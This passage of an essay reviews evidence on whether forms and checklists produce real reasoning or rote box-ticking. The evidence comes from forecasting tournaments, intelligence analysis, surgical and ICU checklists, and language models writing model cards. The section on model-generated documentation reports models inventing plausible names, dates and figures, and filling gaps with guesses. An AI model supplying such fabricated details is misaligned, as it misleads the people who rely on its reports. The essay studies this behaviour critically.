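Chang and colleagues argue that a more focused kind of practice did help, because people who made more forecasts per question tended to be more accurate. But the number of forecasts per question is a poor measure of fluency. A question's score is an average over every day it is open, so someone who revises a forecast when news arrives will score better without having learned to reason better. Keen forecasters may also revise more often. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the best forecasters saw forecasting as a skill that needs deliberate practice and constant attention to current affairs, which is much more than repeated use of a checklist.

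### Naming a principle and using it

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in an explanation. The scores below are adjusted for the difficulty of each question, and lower scores are better.

| Principle ticked | Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
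| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Post-mortem (learn from past results) | 88 | 1.04 |
| Select where to put the effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Norms and protocols of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| At least one box | 4,627 | 0.42 |
| No box | 2,087 | 0.37 |

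Forecasts with at least one principle ticked were slightly less accurate than those with none, so a tick did not in itself indicate quality. People most often ticked hunting for information, which almost any forecaster could claim to have done. Forecasts with comparison classes ticked had the best average score, but people ticked that principle for only 9 per cent of explanations.

These figures don't show which principles work. Post-mortems probably look harmful because people conduct them after a bad forecast. The analysis also treats each explanation as independent, although the same person could write dozens. A few very good forecasters who liked comparison classes could therefore account for much of that result.

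Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) later checked the ticks against what people had written. In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, they trained a program to recognise comparison classes in forecasters' rationales. For example, when asked whether North Korea would launch a longer-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster speculated about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which counts as using a comparison class.

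In the fourth year of the Good Judgment Project, writing down a comparison predicted a forecaster's accuracy better than ticking the box did. The program's score had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy, compared with 0.15 for the forecaster's own ticks, so they can account for about 11 per cent and 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.29 with each other, so people often ticked the box without writing down a comparison, or wrote one without ticking it.

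The program is a rough measure, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings. It looks for words such as "average", "last" and "year", so a forecaster who knew about it could include them by rote.

Karvetski and colleagues also found that better forecasters more often weighed competing arguments. Both findings held among 485 paid online workers in a 2019 tournament, though the correlations were weaker (0.18 for comparison classes and 0.20 for weighing arguments). Cautious words such as "perhaps" correlated with accuracy in 2019 but not in the Good Judgment Project, where training made people sound less tentative.

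The superforecasters, the most practised group in the study, wrote longer rationales over time and stayed well ahead of the others in accuracy. Their rationales averaged 61 words in the second year, 65 in the third and 83 in the fourth. Their accuracy was 0.45 standard deviations better than average at first, then 0.38 and 0.39. However, the group grew each year, so these averages don't follow the same people, and longer rationales aren't necessarily better. The study also used only the first rationale that each forecaster wrote on a question, so the figures wouldn't show whether people began to write "no change" when they updated.

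### What happens when the checklist is the target?

In the fourth year, the Good Judgment Project also ran an experiment that varied what forecasters expected to be judged on. It told some that they would be judged only on how well their rationales followed the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines, others on accuracy, and others on both. The averages for trained forecasters come from Karvetski and colleagues, and here a higher accuracy score is better.

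| Group | Judged by the checklist? | Words per rationale | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | No | 46 | 0.01 |
| Working alone | Yes, together with accuracy | 58 | 0.09 |
| Working alone | Yes, and nothing else | 62 | 0.00 |
| In teams | No | 54 | 0.21 |
| In teams | Yes, together with accuracy | 68 | 0.22 |
| In teams | Yes, and nothing else | 73 | 0.18 |

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) analysed a ten-month forecasting experiment and found that holding people responsible for outcomes had long-term benefits. People who expected to be judged only on the checklist wrote over a third more words but forecast no better. The extra writing looks like box-ticking caused by the incentive, since all these groups had learned the same checklist.

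In three experiments reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that people made better judgements on simple tasks when they were evaluated on their process rather than their outcomes. This advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, and geopolitical forecasting is certainly complex.

### A structured method that did not help

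Intelligence agencies have their own reasoning formats, called structured analytic techniques. After the attacks of September 2001 and the mistakes over Iraq, a 2004 law required American agencies to use them. One of the best known, Richards Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), is meant to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation.

The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). The analyst removes evidence that doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses, adds up only the negative ratings, and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

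*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while B has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B wins because its negative ratings total −1 and A's total −2, although four of the five pieces of evidence strongly support A. The method also omits the principle most closely associated with accuracy in the forecasting tournaments, which is to consider how likely each hypothesis was before the evidence came in.

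In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, the same three researchers, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a man came from. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts learned 12 facts about the man, such as his language and whether he had a job, and how common each was in every tribe. The right answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent. A randomly chosen half of the analysts had half a day's training in ACH and used it. The others worked however they liked.

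| What the analysts did | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each fact distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked whether other assumptions would change the answer | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

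The format led people to do some useful things, but they chose the right tribe about as often as those who didn't use it, and not much more often than if they had guessed. Mandel and colleagues found a similar pattern in the same analysts' ratings. Those using ACH were far better at judging which facts were useful, with a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values against 0.17 for the control group, but this skill was almost unrelated to the accuracy of their final probabilities. The ACH group's probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177 per cent on average, and the control group's to 154 per cent, when they should have added up to 100. Scaling each analyst's figures to total 100 and then averaging across analysts cut the error by 61 per cent, an improvement that careful use of the table had not produced.

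Only five of the 25 analysts followed the method's central rule and compared the tribes by counting just the evidence against them. Most also counted supporting evidence, which Dhami and colleagues regard as an improvement. Participants in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) also failed to apply the method properly. Fluency can't have caused the failures in the British experiment, because the analysts had only just learned the method.

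The format may even have made their work less consistent. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied a scoring rule in the same way to all the evidence, compared with four of the nine control analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Dhami and colleagues connect this with a 2018 critique by Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, who warned that breaking a problem into many small judgements could add random error. Chang and colleagues also warned that a technique aimed at one bias could push people into the opposite one. This could happen, because analysts are not always overconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2018), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined about 2,000 forecasts from intelligence reports and found them accurate but underconfident. A technique that made those analysts doubt themselves more would have made their forecasts worse.

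### What the defenders say

Defenders of structured techniques can object that the experiment tested novices on a short, artificial task. The analysts had 14 months' experience on average and half a day's training. Real cases take weeks, and several people may fill in the table together. The objection is reasonable and matters a great deal for fluency, because an experiment on people who have just learned a method can't show what happens after years of using it.

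Dhami and colleagues argue that the method should have worked better on their task than on a real case with unreliable sources and missing information, because their analysts had all the hypotheses, all the relevant evidence and exact figures. This is plausible, but a table might be most useful when there is too much information to remember.

Longer experience doesn't obviously help either. A small experiment by Lehner and colleagues, which Dhami's paper reviews, found that ACH reduced bias in people with no background in analysis but not in experienced analysts, partly because the analysts were less biased to begin with. This roughly fits the expertise reversal effect, but the analysts were experienced in analysis generally, not necessarily in ACH.

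Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) reviewed 63 intelligence papers from 2013 and 2014 for the RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, and found signs of structured techniques in 18. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that present trends would continue. One of the 18, for example, listed four assumptions behind a widely shared view, weighed the evidence for each and considered what would follow if it was wrong.

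This is fairly weak evidence of better content in real work by professionals. The reviewers knew which papers used the techniques, and analysts may choose to write scenarios when a topic is already uncertain. The review didn't measure accuracy or how often the authors had used a technique before. Artner and colleagues call the review a pilot and warn that the techniques are unlikely to help if they become "mechanical processes or box-checking exercises".

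Another defence, from Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, is that even if the techniques improve accuracy only a little, they leave a record that colleagues can review, and reviews help analysts improve. But the record is useful only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the British experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table. A reviewer could notice the mismatch but would learn little from the table about the analyst's actual reasoning.

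### Is it the feedback?

The tournament forecasters saw their scores, and they kept their skill. Intelligence analysts seldom get similar feedback. When Artner and colleagues did their review, American agencies regularly graded samples of their reports for analytic quality but did not try to assess their accuracy. Feedback may keep a format from being applied by rote. An analyst who fills in a table without thinking might never find out that the answer was wrong, whereas a tournament forecaster would see the error in the next set of scores.

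Some evidence supports this. Chang and colleagues cite several experiments in which feedback improved people's probability judgements. The first-year scenario course also shows that training much like the agencies' own can improve accuracy among people who receive scores.

But the tournaments can't show that feedback was the reason. Trained and untrained forecasters both saw their scores, so the course must have contributed something to the trained group's better results. Feedback also did little to make veterans better than newcomers, although a year of scores should have taught them a good deal if feedback builds skill. It might still have kept them from getting worse, but there was no comparable group that didn't see its scores. The forecasts that Mandel and Barnes examined were good without a tournament, though the forecasters may have had other ways of learning how events turned out.

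The formats also differ. CHAMPS KNOW is a list of suggestions, and forecasters could ignore any that didn't apply. ACH is a fixed sequence of steps with a questionable rule for adding up the evidence. A forecaster who follows good advice by habit may do better than an analyst who carefully follows a bad rule, so the quality of the methods could entirely explain the contrast between the tournaments and the intelligence experiments.

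In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) urge American agencies to bring forecasting methods and structured techniques closer together. An agency that did so could test whether feedback helps practised forecasters keep their skill. It could teach all its analysts the same method, show scores to a randomly chosen half for a year, and then give both halves the same new questions. If the analysts without scores had started to write emptier rationales and make worse forecasts, feedback would be the likely reason that skill lasts.

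## What changes when a language model fills in the form?

Forecasters and analysts usually learn a method while they are also learning about the subject, so it is hard to tell whether experience with the method or with the subject affects their writing. The two are separable in a language model, because it can complete any familiar template smoothly on the first attempt, even if it has no information about the case.

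Suppose the owner of the welding workshop gives a language model HSE's six questions and the words "small welding workshop". The model could easily produce the same answer as the practised author, "Local exhaust ventilation in place, with yearly examination". But the practised author knew that the ventilation existed, while the model's answer would be a guess based on what such workshops tend to have.

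When a model fills in an entry fluently but without substance, it shows that fluency with a format isn't enough for good content. It doesn't show that fluency makes content worse, because a less fluent model would have no more information about bench three. Repetition doesn't make a model's entries worse either, if it starts each job afresh. Its hundredth assessment will be much like its first unless someone gives it the earlier ones to copy.

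### How a program writes a model card

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, collected 4,829 human-written model cards, along with the papers and project pages they linked to, in a dataset called CARDBENCH. They also built a program, CARDGEN, that writes a card by answering 31 questions in seven sections. It handles each question in five steps:

1. A language model splits the question into smaller ones.
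2. The model looks at the section titles of the paper and project page, and picks the sections most likely to contain the answer.
3. It guesses an answer from what it already knows.
4. The program searches the chosen sections for the passages most similar to the guess.
5. The model writes the answer from those passages, playing a role such as "practical ethicist" for the question about bias and risks.

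The guess in step 3 resembles the remembered answers in Logan's theory, except that it determines where the program looks, so the program could miss a passage that nobody would expect. In tests with GPT-3.5, leaving out the guess made most answers worse but made answers about bias, risks and limitations match the sources slightly better.

Reviewers compared the human-written cards for 50 models with cards written by seven language models, three of which appear here.

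| | Human | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.92 | 7.28 | 5.99 | 5.24 |
| Accuracy | 6.66 | 6.56 | 6.04 | 4.51 |

Each row adds up to 36 across the eight authors, as do the numbers from 1 to 8, so the scores are evidently average ranks, with 8 the best. The human cards were usually among the least complete and the most accurate. Ranks can't show how many errors any card contained.

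### What newer programs get wrong

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested a simpler method on 48 popular models that had detailed cards. The researchers removed each card and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the model's paper and remaining files. They told it to cite a source for everything and to write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain an answer.

A jury of language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards. The other 22 averaged 1.41 faulty subsections each, for a total of about 31 out of roughly 1,600, or 2 per cent. Most errors were statements that didn't match the cited file, such as the wrong size for a dataset. In about 23 per cent of the errors, the program had filled a gap with a plausible guess.

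The true error rate could be higher or lower, because no person verified the jury's verdicts and one of the jurors was the same model that wrote the cards. The jurors also saw only the files a card cited, so they couldn't notice when a card left out a warning found in another file.

The sections that the program left empty are more revealing.

| Subsection | Empty in the human cards (of 48) | Empty in the generated cards (of 48) |
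|---|---|---|
| Preparation of the training data | 20 | 7 |
| Preparation of the test data | 36 | 20 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Recommendations | 3 | 11 |

The program found technical details that the human authors had left out, but it more often left the section on caveats and recommendations empty. The human authors had presumably learned some of these from working with the model and never written them down anywhere else, so leaving the section empty was honest.

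In another experiment, though, the same researchers asked an older Gemini model only to move the text of existing cards under standard headings, without adding anything. They checked the results by hand and found unsupported or misread material in 147 of 1,440 subsections (10.2 per cent). Problems were most common under intended users and ethical considerations, each affected in 15 of the 48 cards. Under intended users, the model often listed groups such as researchers, businesses and educators that the original hadn't mentioned. In 10 cards it copied the template's description of the ethics section into the card. This is box-ticking, even though the model had no history of filling in forms for these developers, and it was most common under headings that call for judgement.

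*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on a larger scale, using papers about 2,541 AI models and datasets. Models that filled in more fields didn't always score higher for quality. On model cards, Gemma 3 filled 73 per cent of the expected fields and scored 3.94 out of 5 for quality, while GPT-5 Mini filled only 22 per cent but scored 4.28. The best performer, a Qwen model, filled 79 per cent and scored 4.55, but it had also selected the evidence for the reference cards, which may have given it an advantage.

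The ethics sections were weak here too. When three small models drafted the reference cards, their ethics entries were very similar, mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that an entry is right. Zhang and colleagues advise people to treat generated cards as preliminary drafts, not as a replacement for expert review.

### Does an imposed format make a model reason worse?

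Software often needs a model's answer in JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs can read. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that requiring such formats could harm reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76 per cent of a set of school maths problems in ordinary text and 75 per cent in JSON, but only 49 per cent when the researchers also specified the fields. When asked to join the last letters of names under a strict JSON setting, it always gave the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't inform the answer. On classification tasks, however, the format often improved results, perhaps because it ruled out irrelevant answers.

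Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, a rebuttal from a company that sells software for enforcing output formats, argues that the comparison was unfair. For example, one prompt told the model to "use the tool" without mentioning JSON or naming the fields. Kurt improved the prompts, reran three tasks on one of the models, and found that enforcing a structure raised accuracy by one to four percentage points.

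The criticism of the prompts is convincing, but the new tests don't fully settle the matter. Kurt's main comparison on the last-letter task used prompts that both asked for JSON, and varied only whether software enforced it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) later separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it, and found that most of the harm comes from the request. Six models that anyone can download lost an average of 1 to 7 points on reasoning tests when asked for a format without enforcement. Three of the four commercial models gained slightly. When asked to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents, five models also scored 5 to 16 points lower on writing quality, and removing the markup before grading made little difference.

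JSON has punctuation rules that a risk form doesn't, so these experiments don't directly show how a template affects reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tests this more directly by comparing three prompts for hard maths problems. The first let models solve the problems freely. The second called for prose that covered set points, including the known values, the approach and a check of each step. The third called for the same points in JSON.

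| Model | Free reasoning | Set points in prose | Set points in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The middle column most resembles a risk template. Having to cover the set points lowered the two weaker models' scores by 8 or 9 percentage points and made almost no difference to Sonnet's. This is the opposite of the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance hinders experts. It fits the working-memory account better, since a model with little spare capacity has less left for the problem.

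Haiku's large loss in JSON needs a different explanation, because Lee and colleagues found that formats slightly improved the same model's results. Fan attributes most of the loss to a limit on answer length, which Haiku often reached before finishing. But GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the usual limit.

Stronger models may also have trouble when the problems are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7's score on competition maths fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent, but this was a net loss of only seven problems out of 133. Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues, who found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

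The results are more consistent on the remedy, which is to let the model reason first and fill in the fields afterwards. This recovered 80 per cent of Haiku's loss and 87 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's, and Lee and colleagues found much the same. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that switches automatically from reasoning to filling in the fields. By contrast, when Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answer through a software tool, the model usually wrote no reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60 to 10 per cent.

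A format can also make answers more alike without any repetition. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave models prompts such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word". "Serendipity" made up 41 per cent of the words picked in ordinary chat and 64 per cent of those picked in JSON. This looks like a small version of boilerplate, though one-word answers are very different from risk assessments. Asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied overall, so not every format has this effect.

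### Prompts for forecasting

Forecasting questions, unlike maths problems, don't contain everything needed to answer them. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the models' training data ended. It compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts, many of which set out a method to follow.

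Their version of the Brier score is half the one used in the tournaments, so answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The models averaged about 0.22, which is only slightly better.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start with how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
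| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

Only the two harmful results were statistically significant. Either would eliminate most of the models' small advantage over always answering 50 per cent. The prompts about frequencies and similar events resemble the way good human forecasters use comparison classes, but their benefit could be due to chance.

Bayesian reasoning means starting with a probability and revising it for each piece of evidence, which is sound in principle. The prompt made forecasts bolder. On average, they were 20 percentage points away from 50 per cent, up from 13. This can't fully explain the loss of accuracy, since step-by-step reasoning also made forecasts bolder but not less accurate. Perhaps the models had to invent the numbers that the method requires. If so, the calculation looked careful but had little evidence behind it.

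A second study, which included OpenAI's early reasoning models, found no prompt that reliably helped. But all the models date from 2024, and stronger ones may use the same methods better.

### Details that nobody looked up

Specificity is a useful measure of human writing partly because details take effort. An author who puts the date of the last ventilation test on a form has to look it up or lie. A language model can supply a date without doing any research.

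If the workshop's owner asks for a more specific entry, the model might write, "J. Patel examined the extractor on 12 May 2026 and found no faults." The name and date would give the entry a good specificity score even if J. Patel didn't exist.

The generated model cards contain errors of this kind. The card for a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, listed 80 frequency channels for its audio input and cited the Whisper paper. The model's settings file gives 128, probably because the paper describes earlier versions. Changing 80 to 128 would correct the card without changing its specificity score.

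A model can undermine the other text measures just as easily. If someone asks it to reword last year's assessment, measured stickiness and boilerplate can fall even though nobody has gone back to the workshop.

Someone therefore has to check the details against evidence. If the sources support 15 of a card's 20 specific details, the useful figure is 75 per cent, regardless of the card's length. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* used a thorough but slow method to check the reorganised cards, splitting each original into separate facts, typically 69 per card, and looking for each one in the reorganised version.

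Language models can do some of the checking if they check the right thing. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the public documentation for 50 AI models covered each topic in detail, for less than $3 in total. This is a cheap way to find gaps, but it doesn't check whether the documentation is true, so an invented test result could count as detailed.

Comparing each claim with its source is better, though models make mistakes at this too. A jury of models looked for text under the wrong heading in the reorganised cards and flagged 38 subsections, but the researchers rejected 10 of those verdicts. They didn't check the subsections that the jury had passed. And checking documents wouldn't reveal that the extractor arm is too short if nobody had written that down.

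The remaining check is the person who reviews the draft, and reviewers' overall impressions can differ considerably. Two experts who rated the same set of edited cards for Zhang and colleagues gave average scores of 4.5 and 3.7 out of 5. Their job in the study was to judge quality. A manager with ten minutes to read a polished draft may do worse, especially since a fluent entry doesn't prompt a question the way a blank box does. Researchers could test this by planting false details in drafts and counting how many managers catch. Missed errors could also have legal consequences, since California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk presumably applies whether a person or a model wrote the first draft.

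## What keeps a format from being filled in by rote?

Checking a draft against its sources can catch an invented detail, but it doesn't make anyone examine the case itself. Managers and regulators have tried several ways to get people thinking about the case again. Most tests of these methods come from hospitals, and one involved a tool for writing model cards.

### Judging engagement instead of completion

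If managers check only whether forms are complete, staff will probably complete them. At the University Hospital of Split in Croatia, the director sent a letter saying the surgical checklist was mandatory, managers met department heads, and an audit then reviewed how complete the forms were. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* reports that average completeness rose from 78 to 95 per cent between April 2024 and May 2025, with the section on staff details reaching 100 per cent. These figures count entries on forms, so they can't show whether teams carried out more of the checks or only ticked more boxes.

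An observer can instead watch a team and score how it uses the list. With CheckPOINT, a tool Moyal-Smith and colleagues published in 2023, the observer rates four things from 1 to 7: how much of the list the team covered, how well its members communicated, their attitude and their engagement. A team that recited every item while the surgeon looked elsewhere would score well on coverage and badly on engagement. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Is Your Surgical Safety Checklist Working?* (2024), observers need little training and tend to agree with one another.

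Elam, Louis and colleagues collected 2,032 survey responses and interviewed 51 people in five countries for *Refining Successful Implementation Strategies for the Surgical Safety Checklist in High-Income Contexts* (2024). Practitioners felt that auditing engagement with the checklist promoted more meaningful use than auditing its completion. This is informed opinion, and nobody seems to have tested it by randomly assigning hospitals to the two kinds of audit.

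A little evidence suggests that engagement scores contain information that completion scores don't. OR Manager, a trade magazine, summarises a study of 591 operations, of which 110 had a delay, usually because equipment was missing or broken. Teams had covered about 96 per cent of the checklist items whether or not there was a delay, but they had completed 77.1 per cent of items purposefully in the delayed operations and 80.5 per cent in the others. The gap is small, and teams that take the checklist seriously may also pack the instruments more carefully.

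But engagement scores can't replace a count of the items. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) discusses a Belgian study in which Rennie and colleagues applied CheckPOINT to films of 212 operations on blood vessels. Teams using an electronic checklist covered fewer items than teams using paper, but the other three ratings did not differ significantly, so an audit of engagement alone would have missed the skipped items. Turley helped to develop CheckPOINT, so the commentary's praise for the tool is not entirely independent.

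The Belgian study also found that surgeons with more experience of the procedure were less likely to complete the checklist. This doesn't establish an effect of fluency, because the study compared different surgeons and measured their experience with the procedure rather than with the checklist. The most experienced surgeons may have trained before the checklist existed.

The main drawback is that somebody has to watch, in person or on film, and people who know they are being scored can act engaged. For a written risk assessment, a reviewer could pick one entry and ask its author to explain it. An author who easily wrote "Continue to monitor" would find it harder to defend the entry if the reviewer asked who will monitor what.

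### Relaunching the form

Singapore General Hospital began using the surgical checklist in 2009. After a series of adverse events, it reviewed practice in its operating theatres. HealthXchange, a Singaporean health website, reports that staff did not know the reasons for the list and were at times just ticking boxes. The hospital revised the list and relaunched it in November 2021.

The hospital changed some of the questions. "Any significant blood loss?" became "What is the estimated blood loss?" A surgeon can answer "no" to the old question out of habit, but has to give a figure for the new one. The hospital also cut repetitive questions, after staff complained that the list took longer than some operations, and gave each member of the team a part to lead. It changed how it presented the list, too. The project team toured the departments with stories of accidents in the hospital's own theatres,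 and cast senior surgeons in training videos.

*Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* (Etheridge, Moyal-Smith and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a relaunch of the checklist at two Singaporean teaching hospitals, evidently including this one. After the relaunch, teams completed more of the items and used the list more as its designers intended. Physician's Weekly reports figures from 161 operations before the relaunch and 91 after. Teams were already using the checklist in most operations, so the improvement was in how they used it. Their average score for teamwork and similar skills rose from 37.1 to 42.4. Interruptions caused by equipment fell by 87 per cent, although the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from 22 to 98 per cent.

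This is the most encouraging result for anyone whose form is now filled in by rote, because these hospitals had been using the checklist for years. But the study compared the hospitals with their own past, so other changes could have contributed. The fall in adverse events at Singapore General, from two a quarter to none, is weaker evidence because the hospital began its review after a bad run, and rare events tend to become less frequent after one whatever anyone does.

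It is also unclear whether the new design or the renewed attention helped, because the hospitals changed both at once. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by the US government, describes a review of attempts to improve compliance with the checklist. Hospitals changed how teams delivered it, adapted it to local needs, promoted it or changed their policies, and all four approaches brought some improvement. Perhaps they all helped because someone in charge took an interest, although failed attempts are also less likely to get published.

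A new design is not always enough. *Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room* (Erestam, Haglind and colleagues, 2017) tested a revised checklist at a single Swedish centre. According to the review *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, the teamwork climate did not change significantly and staff often failed to follow the checklist.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Some theatres would get the new wording with only a notice, others would get the full campaign with the old wording, and a third group would get both. It should run for at least two years, because the effect of a campaign is likely to fade. Compliance at the Tunisian hospital dropped after its campaign ended, as one would expect if compliance had risen mainly because of the attention.

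Relaunching may also work by giving staff a say in the form. For *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*, Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023) interviewed 51 surgical staff and administrators. Those who had modified their checklists often described a stronger sense of ownership, but most interviewees had inherited a list that others adapted years before, and some didn't know what had changed or why. Staff who join after a revision don't gain that sense of ownership from it, so a hospital would have to repeat the exercise every few years.

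### Having someone else ask

The clearest test of whether a form changes decisions comes from an intensive care unit in Chicago, where two teams of doctors admitted patients on alternate days and used the same daily checklist. In *Prompting Physicians to Address a Daily Checklist and Process of Care*, Weiss, Moazed and colleagues (2011) gave one team a prompter, a junior doctor who was not treating the patients. If the team failed to discuss one of six items on its morning round, the prompter asked a scripted question, such as how long a central line (a tube into a large vein) had been in and whether the team wanted to keep it.

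The prompter had to ask about something on 65 per cent of patient-days. Weiss told Medical Xpress (2011) that doctors would sometimes fill in the checklist without letting it guide their decisions. The unit had introduced the checklist only three months before the study began, and senior doctors rotated through every few weeks, so doctors needed little practice to start filling it in by rote.

Of the prompted team's 140 patients, 14 (10.0 per cent) died in hospital, compared with 26 of the other team's 125 (20.8 per cent). The other team had the checklist but no prompter, and its patients died about as often as patients had before the checklist existed. But the difference between the teams is based on only 40 deaths, and the details raise doubts about what the prompts did.

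| Item | Days on which the prompter had to ask | Prompted team | Unprompted team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary catheter | 41% | 3 days | 4 days |
| Antibiotics without a confirmed infection | 36% | 2 days | 3 days |
| Central line | 26% | 3 days | 5 days |
| Drugs to prevent blood clots | 1.5% | 96% of eligible days | 76% of eligible days |
| Drugs to prevent stress ulcers | 1.0% | 93% of eligible days | 83% of eligible days |

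The prompter asked most often about urinary catheters, but the difference between the teams on catheters could be due to chance. The prompter almost never had to ask about drugs to prevent blood clots, yet the prompted team gave them far more consistently than the other team. Doctors who expect a question may deal with the matter before anyone asks, or the prompted team may already have been better. The study can't rule out the second explanation because nobody observed the unprompted team's rounds.

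Later trials support prompting's effect on decisions but not on deaths. *A clinical trial comparing physician prompting with an unprompted automated electronic checklist*, published by the same group in 2013, included 296 patients. Prompted doctors stopped or narrowed antibiotics more than four times as often as doctors who had only an electronic checklist, but deaths did not differ significantly. The unprompted team used antibiotics about as sparingly as the prompted team had two years earlier, which Weiss and colleagues think may reflect a lasting change in the unit's culture. If so, people can keep a prompted habit after the prompting stops.

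A far larger trial, CHECKLIST-ICU (2016), randomly assigned 118 Brazilian intensive care units either to carry on as usual or to adopt a routine in which a nurse read a checklist aloud on the round, the team set goals for the day, and a nurse contacted the doctor on call each afternoon about anything unfinished. Critical Care Reviews reports that 32.9 per cent of patients died in the units with the routine and 34.8 per cent in the others. Patients in the units with the routine were slightly less ill to begin with, and after adjustment the difference disappeared.

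Staff did change some of their practices. Patients had a urinary catheter on 63 per cent of days with the routine and 75 per cent without it. The comparison units had no checklist, so the trial can't separate the effect of the prompting from that of the rest of the package. The trial lasted no more than six months, and The Hospitalist suggests a longer trial might have found better outcomes.

Prompting therefore seems to be a good way to turn an entry into a decision, though the halving of deaths in Chicago was probably mostly luck or a difference between the teams. It takes another person's time every day, and Weiss and colleagues concede that using a doctor for this was an artificial feature of their study. It would take less time in the welding workshop, where a colleague could read the form once a year and ask when anyone last held a long plate under the extractor. The question works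 because it is about this particular bench. If the colleague asks the same thing every year, the form's author may learn a stock answer.

### Prompts inside the tool

Software can prompt authors with almost no human effort per form. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) introduces DocML, a tool that displays the sections of a model card next to the code while a data scientist develops the model. It shows a short explanation when the author hovers over a heading, links to good examples, and warns an author who tries to export a card with empty sections. It also links sections of the card to the code they describe, so an author who changes the code can find the text to update.

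Sixteen data scientists tried two tasks of about 20 minutes each, half of them with DocML. They had to choose a model and complete its card, then build a new model and update the card. All had been told about model cards. The card they started with was incomplete and contradicted the code in three places, which the researchers did not mention.

| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without (8 people) |
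|---|---|---|
| Wrote about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Contradictions corrected, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

The ethics entries had some substance. One discussed the sensitive information the model used and how it might affect two particular groups of people. But the numbers are tiny. If three of the sixteen were always going to write about ethics, chance alone would put all three in the same group one time in five. A technical fault also kept one of the three from opening DocML until the end of the second task.

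The tool did not help people correct errors, although the links to the code made it easier to find the relevant passages. So it may have led authors to consider more topics without making the cards more accurate.

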